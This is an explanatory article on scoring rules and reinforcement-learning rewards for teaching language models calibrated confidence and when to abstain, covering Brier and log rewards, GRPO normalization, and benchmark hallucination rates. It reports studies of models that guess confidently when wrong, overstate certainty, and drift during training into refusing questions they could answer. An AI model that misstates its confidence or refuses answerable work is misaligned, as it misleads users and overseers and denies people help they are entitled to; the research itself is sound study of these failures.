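Differences in reasoning length complicate the comparison. Responses averaged 454 tokens with the log reward, 1,089 with the Brier reward and 2,692 with Beta(8,8). The Brier-trained model may have gained information partly because it wrote more before deciding.

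### Choosing the evidence as well as the probability

*AlphaBet* trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, to search for news articles itself before forecasting. The training used 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket and asked for forecasts on several dates before each outcome. The main runs used the Brier score as the reward, and the log score appeared only in a side experiment. The paper's log score has a minimum probability, which makes it improper. This is one reason to prefer the Brier score, though the paper doesn't give it as its reason.

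On 230 later events, accuracy rose from 41.6% to 50.5%, and the Brier score, summed over possible outcomes, fell from 0.731 to 0.626. A forecast that gave each outcome the same probability would have scored 0.771.

To find out where the improvement came from, the researchers gave the original and trained models the same two sets of articles, one of which the trained model had chosen. The trained model's Brier score was about 0.06 lower on both sets. Using the articles chosen by the trained model lowered either model's score by only 0.011 to 0.016. Most of the improvement therefore came from turning evidence into better probabilities, and the bounded reward was enough to teach this.

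### How normalization can cancel the penalty

Tan and colleagues, Turtel and colleagues and *AlphaBet* all left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, a common step in reinforcement learning that can distort the probabilities a model learns to state. GRPO is an algorithm that draws a group of responses to the same question and subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. It then divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. Responses with a positive result become more likely, and those with a negative result become less likely.

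Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and half the forecasts in a group are 80% and the other half are 90%. The table shows their log rewards before and after normalization.

| Outcome | Reward for 80% | Reward for 90% | Normalized, 80% | Normalized, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | −0.22 | −0.11 | −1 | +1 |
| Event doesn't happen | −1.61 | −2.30 | +1 | −1 |
| Average | −0.50 | −0.54 | −0.6 | +0.6 |

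Before normalization, the honest forecast of 80% has a better average reward than a forecast of 90%, which gains a little when the event happens but loses much more when it doesn't. Normalization makes the gain and the loss the same size, so the 90% forecast now has the better average because it scores higher more often. By the same reasoning, 95% then does better than 90%, and 99% better than 95%.

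Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, first found this effect in a simulation. They created 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each category with its own chance of "yes", and used the log score as the reward to train a very simple model to choose a probability between 1% and 99%. With normalization, the model learned to choose 99% for every category with a chance above 50% and 1% for every category below it. Its ECE was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without normalization.

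They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict the results of real gene-editing experiments. For each pair of a gene and a cell trait, the model gave the probability that disrupting the gene would strongly affect the trait.

| Algorithm | ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without normalization | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.038 | 67% |

RLOO also compares responses within a group but doesn't divide by the spread of their rewards. All four models were trained on the same log reward and were about equally accurate, but only the one trained with ordinary GRPO was badly overconfident, which a check of accuracy alone would not have shown.

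*AlphaBet* extends the analysis to questions with more than two outcomes. In a large group, normalization makes training push the model toward distorted probabilities. Each is the outcome's true probability divided by the spread of rewards when that outcome occurs, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. In the example above, the spread is 0.059 if the event happens and 0.347 if it doesn't, so training pushes the model toward 96% instead of 80%. With several outcomes, the distortion can also flatten the forecast or move probability between outcomes.

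Bounded rewards such as the Brier score don't prevent the problem. In *AlphaBet*, training with normalization worsened the forecasts' log loss and Brier score under both the log and the Brier reward, while accuracy stayed about the same. Here too, the distortion made the forecasts too extreme.

### Training without sampled answers

A model that outputs probabilities for a fixed list of options doesn't need reinforcement learning if the correct answers are known. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) describe such a model in *Narrow Decision Models*. It sends court documents to the right department, and they trained it directly on log loss plus a bounded quadratic score, which keeps a few mislabelled documents from dominating training.

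A reward for sampled answers can have the same effect as the Brier score. Suppose the model picks an option at random according to its own probabilities, and the option it picks had probability p. The reward is 1 − p if the option is right and −p if it is wrong. The average update is then exactly half the Brier score's update, but each individual update is noisier.

If a model gets a reward of 1 for a right choice and 0 for a wrong one, its expected reward is the probability it assigns to the right option. Maximising this is the same as fine-tuning on plain probability, and it favours certainty in the most likely answer. Antunes and colleagues therefore expect training on correctness alone to make the model overconfident.

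### An agent's confidence during a task

An AI agent may take dozens of steps before it succeeds or fails, and its chance of success changes along the way. Raghu and colleagues proposed scoring the agent's stated chance of eventual success after every step, then taking a weighted average of the scores. This average is strictly proper for the whole series of forecasts if each step's score is strictly proper and the weights are positive and fixed in advance. They used log loss by default and gave more weight to early steps, when a person still has time to intervene. They used the score to evaluate the agent's confidence and did not train the agent on it.

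Gemma 4 31B attempted 201 tasks from Tau2-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations. Its stated confidence was nearly always around 90%, 95% or 100%. Its average log loss was 5.66 higher than if it had always stated the overall success rate.

An excess this large must come mostly from claims of near certainty, because a failed task has a log loss of only 3.0 at 95% confidence and 4.6 at 99%. A failure at exactly 100% would make the log loss infinite, so the average depends on how the software caps confidence.

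The researchers then recalibrated the confidence by rescaling and shifting its logit (Platt scaling). Log loss improved by 5.67, leaving the agent very slightly better than the constant forecast. AUROC changed by only 0.01, because recalibration barely altered how the tasks ranked by confidence. The agent's original confidence contained little information about which tasks would succeed, and recalibration mainly corrected its overconfidence. Overconfidence matters when a system uses the stated probability to decide whether to hand a task to a person. With the original figures, a rule to ask for help below 80% confidence would seldom have been triggered, however often the agent was failing.

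## Penalties for wrong answers and the drift into refusal

A model can also act on its own doubt by declining to answer. Most tests of language models discourage this because they give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess therefore never scores worse than "I don't know", as with a training reward for correctness alone. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai et al., 2026) reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that only WildBench gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and very little. Developers choose training data, methods and finished models partly by such scores, which favours models that guess.

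Models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how often they guess. On the 4,326 factual questions of SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the other 63.2%. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to always make its best guess, its accuracy rose by 5.8 percentage points and its error rate by 55.9.

Log loss contributes to false answers earlier, during pretraining. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model calibrated in a certain weak sense must get facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, wrong at a rate close to the share of training examples whose question appears only once. If there were 100 million examples about birthdays, and 20% of them had questions that appeared only once, the error rate would almost certainly be at least 18%. Models pretrained on log loss usually have this kind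 of calibration. A model that declined to answer every question it had seen only once would make fewer errors, but it would no longer match its training text, so its log loss would be higher.

### A penalty that sets the threshold

Kalai and colleagues first proposed a different grading scheme in 2025. The grader chooses a threshold t, states it in the question, and scores the response as follows:

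- a right answer earns 1 point
- "I don't know" earns 0
- a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points

If the model's answer has a chance p of being right, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

This is positive only when p is above t, so the model should answer only when its confidence is above t. Engineers call this Chow's rule, after a 1970 paper on pattern recognition.

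| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score for answering when 80% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.00 |
| 0.99 | 99 | −19.00 |

The penalty has no upper limit and grows much faster than log loss, which is only 4.6 for an error made with 99% confidence. But a bounded score can create the same incentive. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" t. The model should again answer only when its chance of being right is above t, because subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives the scheme with the penalty. On a single question, 0.99 points for abstaining therefore calls for as much caution as a penalty of 99 points for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues used the version with credit for abstaining in their main experiment because it is easier to explain.

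### How thresholds lead to the Brier score and log loss

The choice between a penalty and a credit changes how much each threshold counts when questions with different thresholds are combined. Weighting the thresholds is also how the grading scheme produces both of the main scoring rules.

Suppose a model always writes an answer and states a confidence q. Software then shows the answer to users whose threshold is below q and "I don't know" to everyone else. With credit for abstaining, a right answer earns 1 point for each user who sees it and t points for each user who doesn't. If users' thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average scores are

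- right answer: q + (1 − q²)/2 = 1 − (1 − q)²/2
- wrong answer: (1 − q²)/2 = 1/2 − q²/2

Doubling these scores and subtracting 1 gives the RLCR reward, which is 1 − (1 − q)² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one. Averaging the version with penalties evenly gives the Brier-log hybrid instead.

To get log loss, weight each threshold by 1/(t(1 − t)) and keep the credit for abstaining. These weights add up to infinity, so the thresholds have to run from a small number ε to 1 − ε. For a right answer, the thresholds below q contribute the integral of 1/(t(1 − t)), and those above q contribute the integral of 1/(1 − t). A wrong answer earns only the second part. Apart from a constant that both share, the totals are

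- right answer: ln q + ln((1 − ε)/ε)
- wrong answer: ln(1 − q)

This is log loss with the sign reversed, plus a correctness reward of ln((1 − ε)/ε). If ε is 0.001, the correctness reward is 6.9. When the log reward is clipped to the same range, that is just enough to stop a model from gaining by giving up.

Log loss gives most of its weight to users who want an answer at almost any risk and users who want near certainty. With ε at 0.001, thresholds below 0.1 have 34% of the total weight and those above 0.9 have another 34%. Under the Brier score, each of these ranges has about 10%.

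### Stating the threshold in the prompt

Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models of late 2025 on SimpleQA, with the scoring scheme stated in each question. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores, so each would have done better by declining every question.

The researchers also tried to reduce wrong answers by having each model answer twice, check whether its answers agreed, and abstain if they didn't.

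| Model | Accuracy, scheme not stated | Accuracy with the check | Score with a stated penalty of 1 | Score with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check for every model, but one who applied the stated penalty would adopt it for all of them. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a threshold when they ask a chatbot a question.

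*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* describes an early, failed attempt to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct to follow a threshold stated in the prompt. Each mathematics problem used in training had a randomly chosen threshold and a matching penalty, but the threshold hardly changed the model's behaviour. The model declined to answer too often at a threshold of 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty, and still gave wrong answers at a threshold of 1.

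*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to the training algorithm, GRPO, which subtracts the average reward in a group of responses from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If four of eight responses are right and four are wrong, the rewards are 1 and −1 at a threshold of 0.5, and 1 and −9 at a threshold of 0.9. GRPO converts both pairs to 1 and −1, so the size of the penalty is lost. It is preserved only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, which were rare.

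He and colleagues removed the division, but the largest penalties could then dominate training, so they multiplied all the rewards for a given threshold t by (1 − t)ᵇ. This doesn't change the best decision, because it scales all three rewards equally. Setting b = 0 keeps the original penalty. At b = 1, a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t, so no penalty exceeds 1.

They raised b steadily from 0 to 1 during training. With b fixed at 0, the model soon learned to treat different thresholds differently, but its abstention rate swung sharply. With b fixed at 1, it abstained at nearly the same rate whatever the threshold. Larger penalties therefore seem to have helped the model learn when to abstain, although no training threshold was above 0.9, so no penalty exceeded 9. Overall results on the final benchmarks were broadly similar across the choices of b.

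With this method, called RLEC, a 4-billion-parameter model declined about 19% of questions at a threshold of 0.1 and 49% at 0.9. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, short of the 90% requested. The next table compares RLEC with RLCR, using RLCR's stated confidence to decide which of its answers to keep. The shortfall is the average amount by which accuracy fell below the threshold. The score is 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, where t is the threshold. All figures are averages over eight benchmarks.

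| Model and method | Accuracy when answering everything | Shortfall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, RLCR | 46.4% | 0.156 | 0.173 |
| Qwen3-4B, RLEC | 46.6% | 0.114 | 0.153 |
| Qwen3-30B, RLCR | 52.1% | 0.092 | 0.146 |
| Qwen3-30B, RLEC | 52.4% | 0.083 | 0.188 |

RLEC stayed closer to the requested accuracy with both models, but scored better only with the larger one. It also allowed finer control. Its abstention rate on competition mathematics rose steadily as the threshold increased in steps of 0.01, whereas RLCR's model stated its confidence only in steps of 0.1.

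Neither method worked well on obscure facts. On a verified version of SimpleQA, the larger RLEC model could answer only 8.3% of questions correctly, and its score of −0.132 was lower than it would have received for declining them all.

### Brier and log rewards averaged over thresholds

After stated thresholds failed, *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* had the model answer every question and state its confidence. It trained one version with the reward averaged evenly over thresholds, which gives the Brier reward, and another with the clipped log reward.

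They then applied every possible threshold to the stated confidences and calculated the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. The "gain" in the table is the logarithm of the factor by which this ratio improved over answering everything, so a gain of 1.10 means the ratio roughly tripled. The calibration error is a smoothed form of ECE that doesn't depend on bins. AIME is a mathematics competition, and BeyondAIME is a set of 100 problems at least as hard as AIME's hardest.

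| Test and reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, Brier | 75.5% | 0.032 | 0.955 | 1.15 |
| AIME 2024, log | 70.1% | 0.075 | 0.894 | 1.32 |
| AIME 2025, Brier | 62.1% | 0.077 | 0.951 | 1.10 |
| AIME 2025, log | 63.8% | 0.084 | 0.900 | 1.35 |
| BeyondAIME, Brier | 39.5% | 0.177 | 0.902 | 0.80 |
| BeyondAIME, log | 36.4% | 0.174 | 0.854 | 1.10 |

The log-trained model had the larger gain on all three tests, so applying the thresholds removed more of its wrong answers relative to its right ones. This fits the extra weight the log reward gives to demanding users. The Brier-trained model was better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones, and was better calibrated on both AIME tests. On BeyondAIME, it even had the lower log loss, 0.53 compared with 0.72.

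The gain only partly measures useful caution, because a model can raise it by withholding many right answers along with its wrong ones. The researchers also used different training algorithms, PPO for the Brier version and GRPO for the log version, because they found GRPO more stable with the log reward. Standard GRPO divides by the spread of rewards, which can distort stated confidence, so some of the differences may come from the algorithm rather than the reward.

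PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward by minimizing squared error. The critic's prediction can serve as another source of confidence, and it gives the model no way to earn reward by failing. On BeyondAIME, the critic for a model trained only on correctness had a calibration error of 0.061 and a gain of 1.20, better than either stated confidence. But on SimpleQA, whose questions were far from the mathematics used in training, the critic's calibration error was 0.665, compared with 0.459 for the Brier-trained model's stated confidence.

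### Why training can drift into refusing everything

A penalty for wrong answers that is ideal for a perfectly rational test-taker can still be a bad training reward. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* how training with such a penalty can teach a model to refuse even questions it can answer.

Suppose half the questions are easy, with a 90% chance of a right answer, and half are hard, with a 20% chance. The penalty is 4.5 points, so the threshold is 82%. Answering an easy question earns 0.45 points on average, and answering a hard one loses 3.4. The best policy is to answer only the easy questions, which earns an average of 0.225 points across all questions, while answering everything loses an average of 1.475.

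Early in training, the model may be poor at telling easy questions from hard ones, and its decisions about both depend on many of the same parameters. The hard questions push those parameters towards refusal much more strongly than the easy ones push them towards answering, so the model becomes less likely to answer either kind.

Let a be the probability that it answers a given question, v the logit of a, and m the average reward for answering. The expected reward is am, because refusing earns 0. The slope of a with respect to v is a(1 − a), so the reward's push on the logit is

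a(1 − a)m.

As a approaches zero, so does the push, even for an easy question that the model should answer. The model rarely tries such questions, so it gets almost no reward for answering them.

Developers usually add an anchor, a penalty with strength β for moving away from the original model. It uses a measure called KL divergence. If the original logit was v₀, the anchor's pull back towards it is

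βa(1 − a)(v₀ − v).

The anchor's gradient contains the same factor a(1 − a), so it shrinks along with the reward's gradient. The table shows both gradients for an easy question, with β = 0.01 and an original model that answered 88% of the time.

| Probability of answering | Push from the reward | Pull from the anchor |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.11 | 0.005 |
| 1% | 0.0045 | 0.0007 |
| 0.01% | 0.00005 | 0.00001 |

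The anchor's penalty is also too small to rule out refusing every question. In this example, that penalty is β ln(1/0.12), or about 0.02 points per question, while refusing every question improves the original model's score by 1.3 points per question.

Measuring the divergence in the opposite direction would change this. Apart from a constant, the reversed anchor equals the trained model's log loss when it predicts the original model's choices. The original model often answered, so this loss grows without limit as the trained model's probability of answering approaches zero. The unlimited penalty would therefore work against refusal, but only weakly. Che and colleagues calculate that it would keep the answer rate above a level roughly proportional to β, around 1% in the example.

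The proof of the collapse requires that answering everything loses points on average, that the questions share a limited set of internal signals, and that refusing is one of the model's actions during training. Under these conditions, the model can escape near-total refusal, but this can take an extremely long time. If each question instead had its own logit, a weak anchor would let the model settle on nearly the right decision for each.

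A developer could easily miss the problem. In the example, the average reward rises from about −1.3 towards 0, which looks like steady improvement, and nothing in the training curve shows that a better policy would have earned 0.225.

GRPO adds another distortion because it divides by the spread of rewards. If one response in a group of 16 is an answer and the rest are refusals, the answer's normalized reward is 3.9 if it is right and −3.9 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty was. Once answers become this rare, training has the same effect as if the penalty were 1 and the threshold 50%. With a nominal threshold of 82%, it would then encourage the model to answer questions it has, say, a 60% chance of getting right.

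### The collapse in real models

Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions, chosen so that answering everything would lose points. They required the model's first token to mark either an answer or a refusal, so they could read off its exact probability of answering. They used an algorithm that doesn't divide by the spread of rewards.

The researchers tracked 500 easy questions that were not in the training data. Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of answering them fell from almost 100% to 0.8% or less, and by step 8,000 it was at most 0.002%. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. The same thing happened in all three runs.

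A control experiment removed the reward signal from the hard questions and left everything else the same. The median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 100%. This is strong evidence that the penalties on hard questions caused the refusals on easy ones.

In a single run, the 7-billion-parameter version collapsed just as quickly, then answered almost nothing for about 6,000 steps. It recovered between steps 6,300 and 7,900, and its median probability of answering returned to 100%. The mean was only 65%, so the model still refused many questions it could answer.

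Other researchers have trained models to abstain without runaway refusal. Che and colleagues point to TruthRL, which penalizes wrong answers by only 1, and suggest that answering every training question may not have lost points on average. The same could be true of RLEC. Its original penalty averages about 1.4 across its training thresholds, so answering everything loses points only if accuracy is below 58%. Once b reaches 1, that cutoff falls to about 41%. Smaller penalties may therefore have kept RLEC from collapsing into refusal, although He and colleagues did not test this.

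Che and colleagues tested models from only one family, on question sets built to meet the conditions for collapse. They did not test refusals written as ordinary sentences, where no single token decides whether the model will answer.

### Training the confidence and refusing later

Che and colleagues' remedy is to make the model answer every question during training and report a confidence. Software applies the threshold only when people use the model. If the reward is α for a right answer minus the Brier score, the slope of the expected reward with respect to the stated confidence q is

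2(p − q).

This has no factor that vanishes when the model refuses, because it never refuses during training.

The correctness reward α should be greater than 1. The slope of the expected reward with respect to p, the probability that the answer is correct, is α − 1 + 2q, where q is the model's stated confidence. With α = 1, the slope is zero when the model states zero confidence, so the model has no incentive to improve its answers. RLCR uses exactly 1, which is enough to keep a model from gaining reward by giving up, but still leaves it without that incentive at zero confidence.

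A proper score can still fail if it is constant over some range of confidences. In a simulation, Che and colleagues made the Brier reward constant for confidences below the threshold. The rule was still proper, though not strictly proper, but the model's confidence moved to the threshold and the model made worse decisions about when to answer.

They trained the same Qwen models on the same mixture with α = 2. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of questions answered after applying the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the Brier score fell from 0.27 to 0.22. The 7-billion-parameter model finished with 98% of questions answered, 94% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.05.

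In these tests, a small added layer read the confidence from the model's internal numbers. If the model has to write its confidence as text, the token probabilities can again make the gradient vanish near zero confidence. Che and colleagues expect this to do little harm in practice because language models usually start out overconfident.

In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on the RLCR reward. Its accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%, while its average written confidence fell from 87% to 40%. The share of its wrong answers given with more than 70% confidence fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

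They also trained a model to write a warning marker whenever its reasoning seemed unreliable, while still giving an answer. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it. A wrong answer lost 2 points without the marker and none with it. Using the marker therefore gives a higher expected score when the chance of being right is below 4/7, or about 57%. Confident factual errors with no marker fell from 48.5% to 4.3% of wrong answers. This scoring encourages warnings without rewarding the model for not answering, and other software can respond to the marker by looking up evidence or withholding the answer.

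### How often current models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics that penalizes wrong answers. Its main score, which runs from −100 to 100, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining. This is the scheme Kalai and colleagues proposed, with a penalty of 1, so a model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure. Che and colleagues count at least 33 negative scores among the more than 36 models in the 2025 results.

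The firm behind the benchmark, Artificial Analysis, also publishes a "hallucination rate". This is the percentage of questions a model guessed on, among those it could not answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page earlier in 2026 gave the lowest rate as 17%, for a version of Grok 4.20. Two newer models, both from Google, have since had lower rates. Artificial Analysis published the GPT-6.2 Astra figure below in November 2026, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, and the other three in October, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*

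| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

If two models each answered half the questions correctly, the one with a rate of 59% would have a main score of 20.5 and the one with a rate of 4% would have a score of 48. The rate alone can mislead, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. Its main score would be 0, still higher than the scores of most models tested in 2025.
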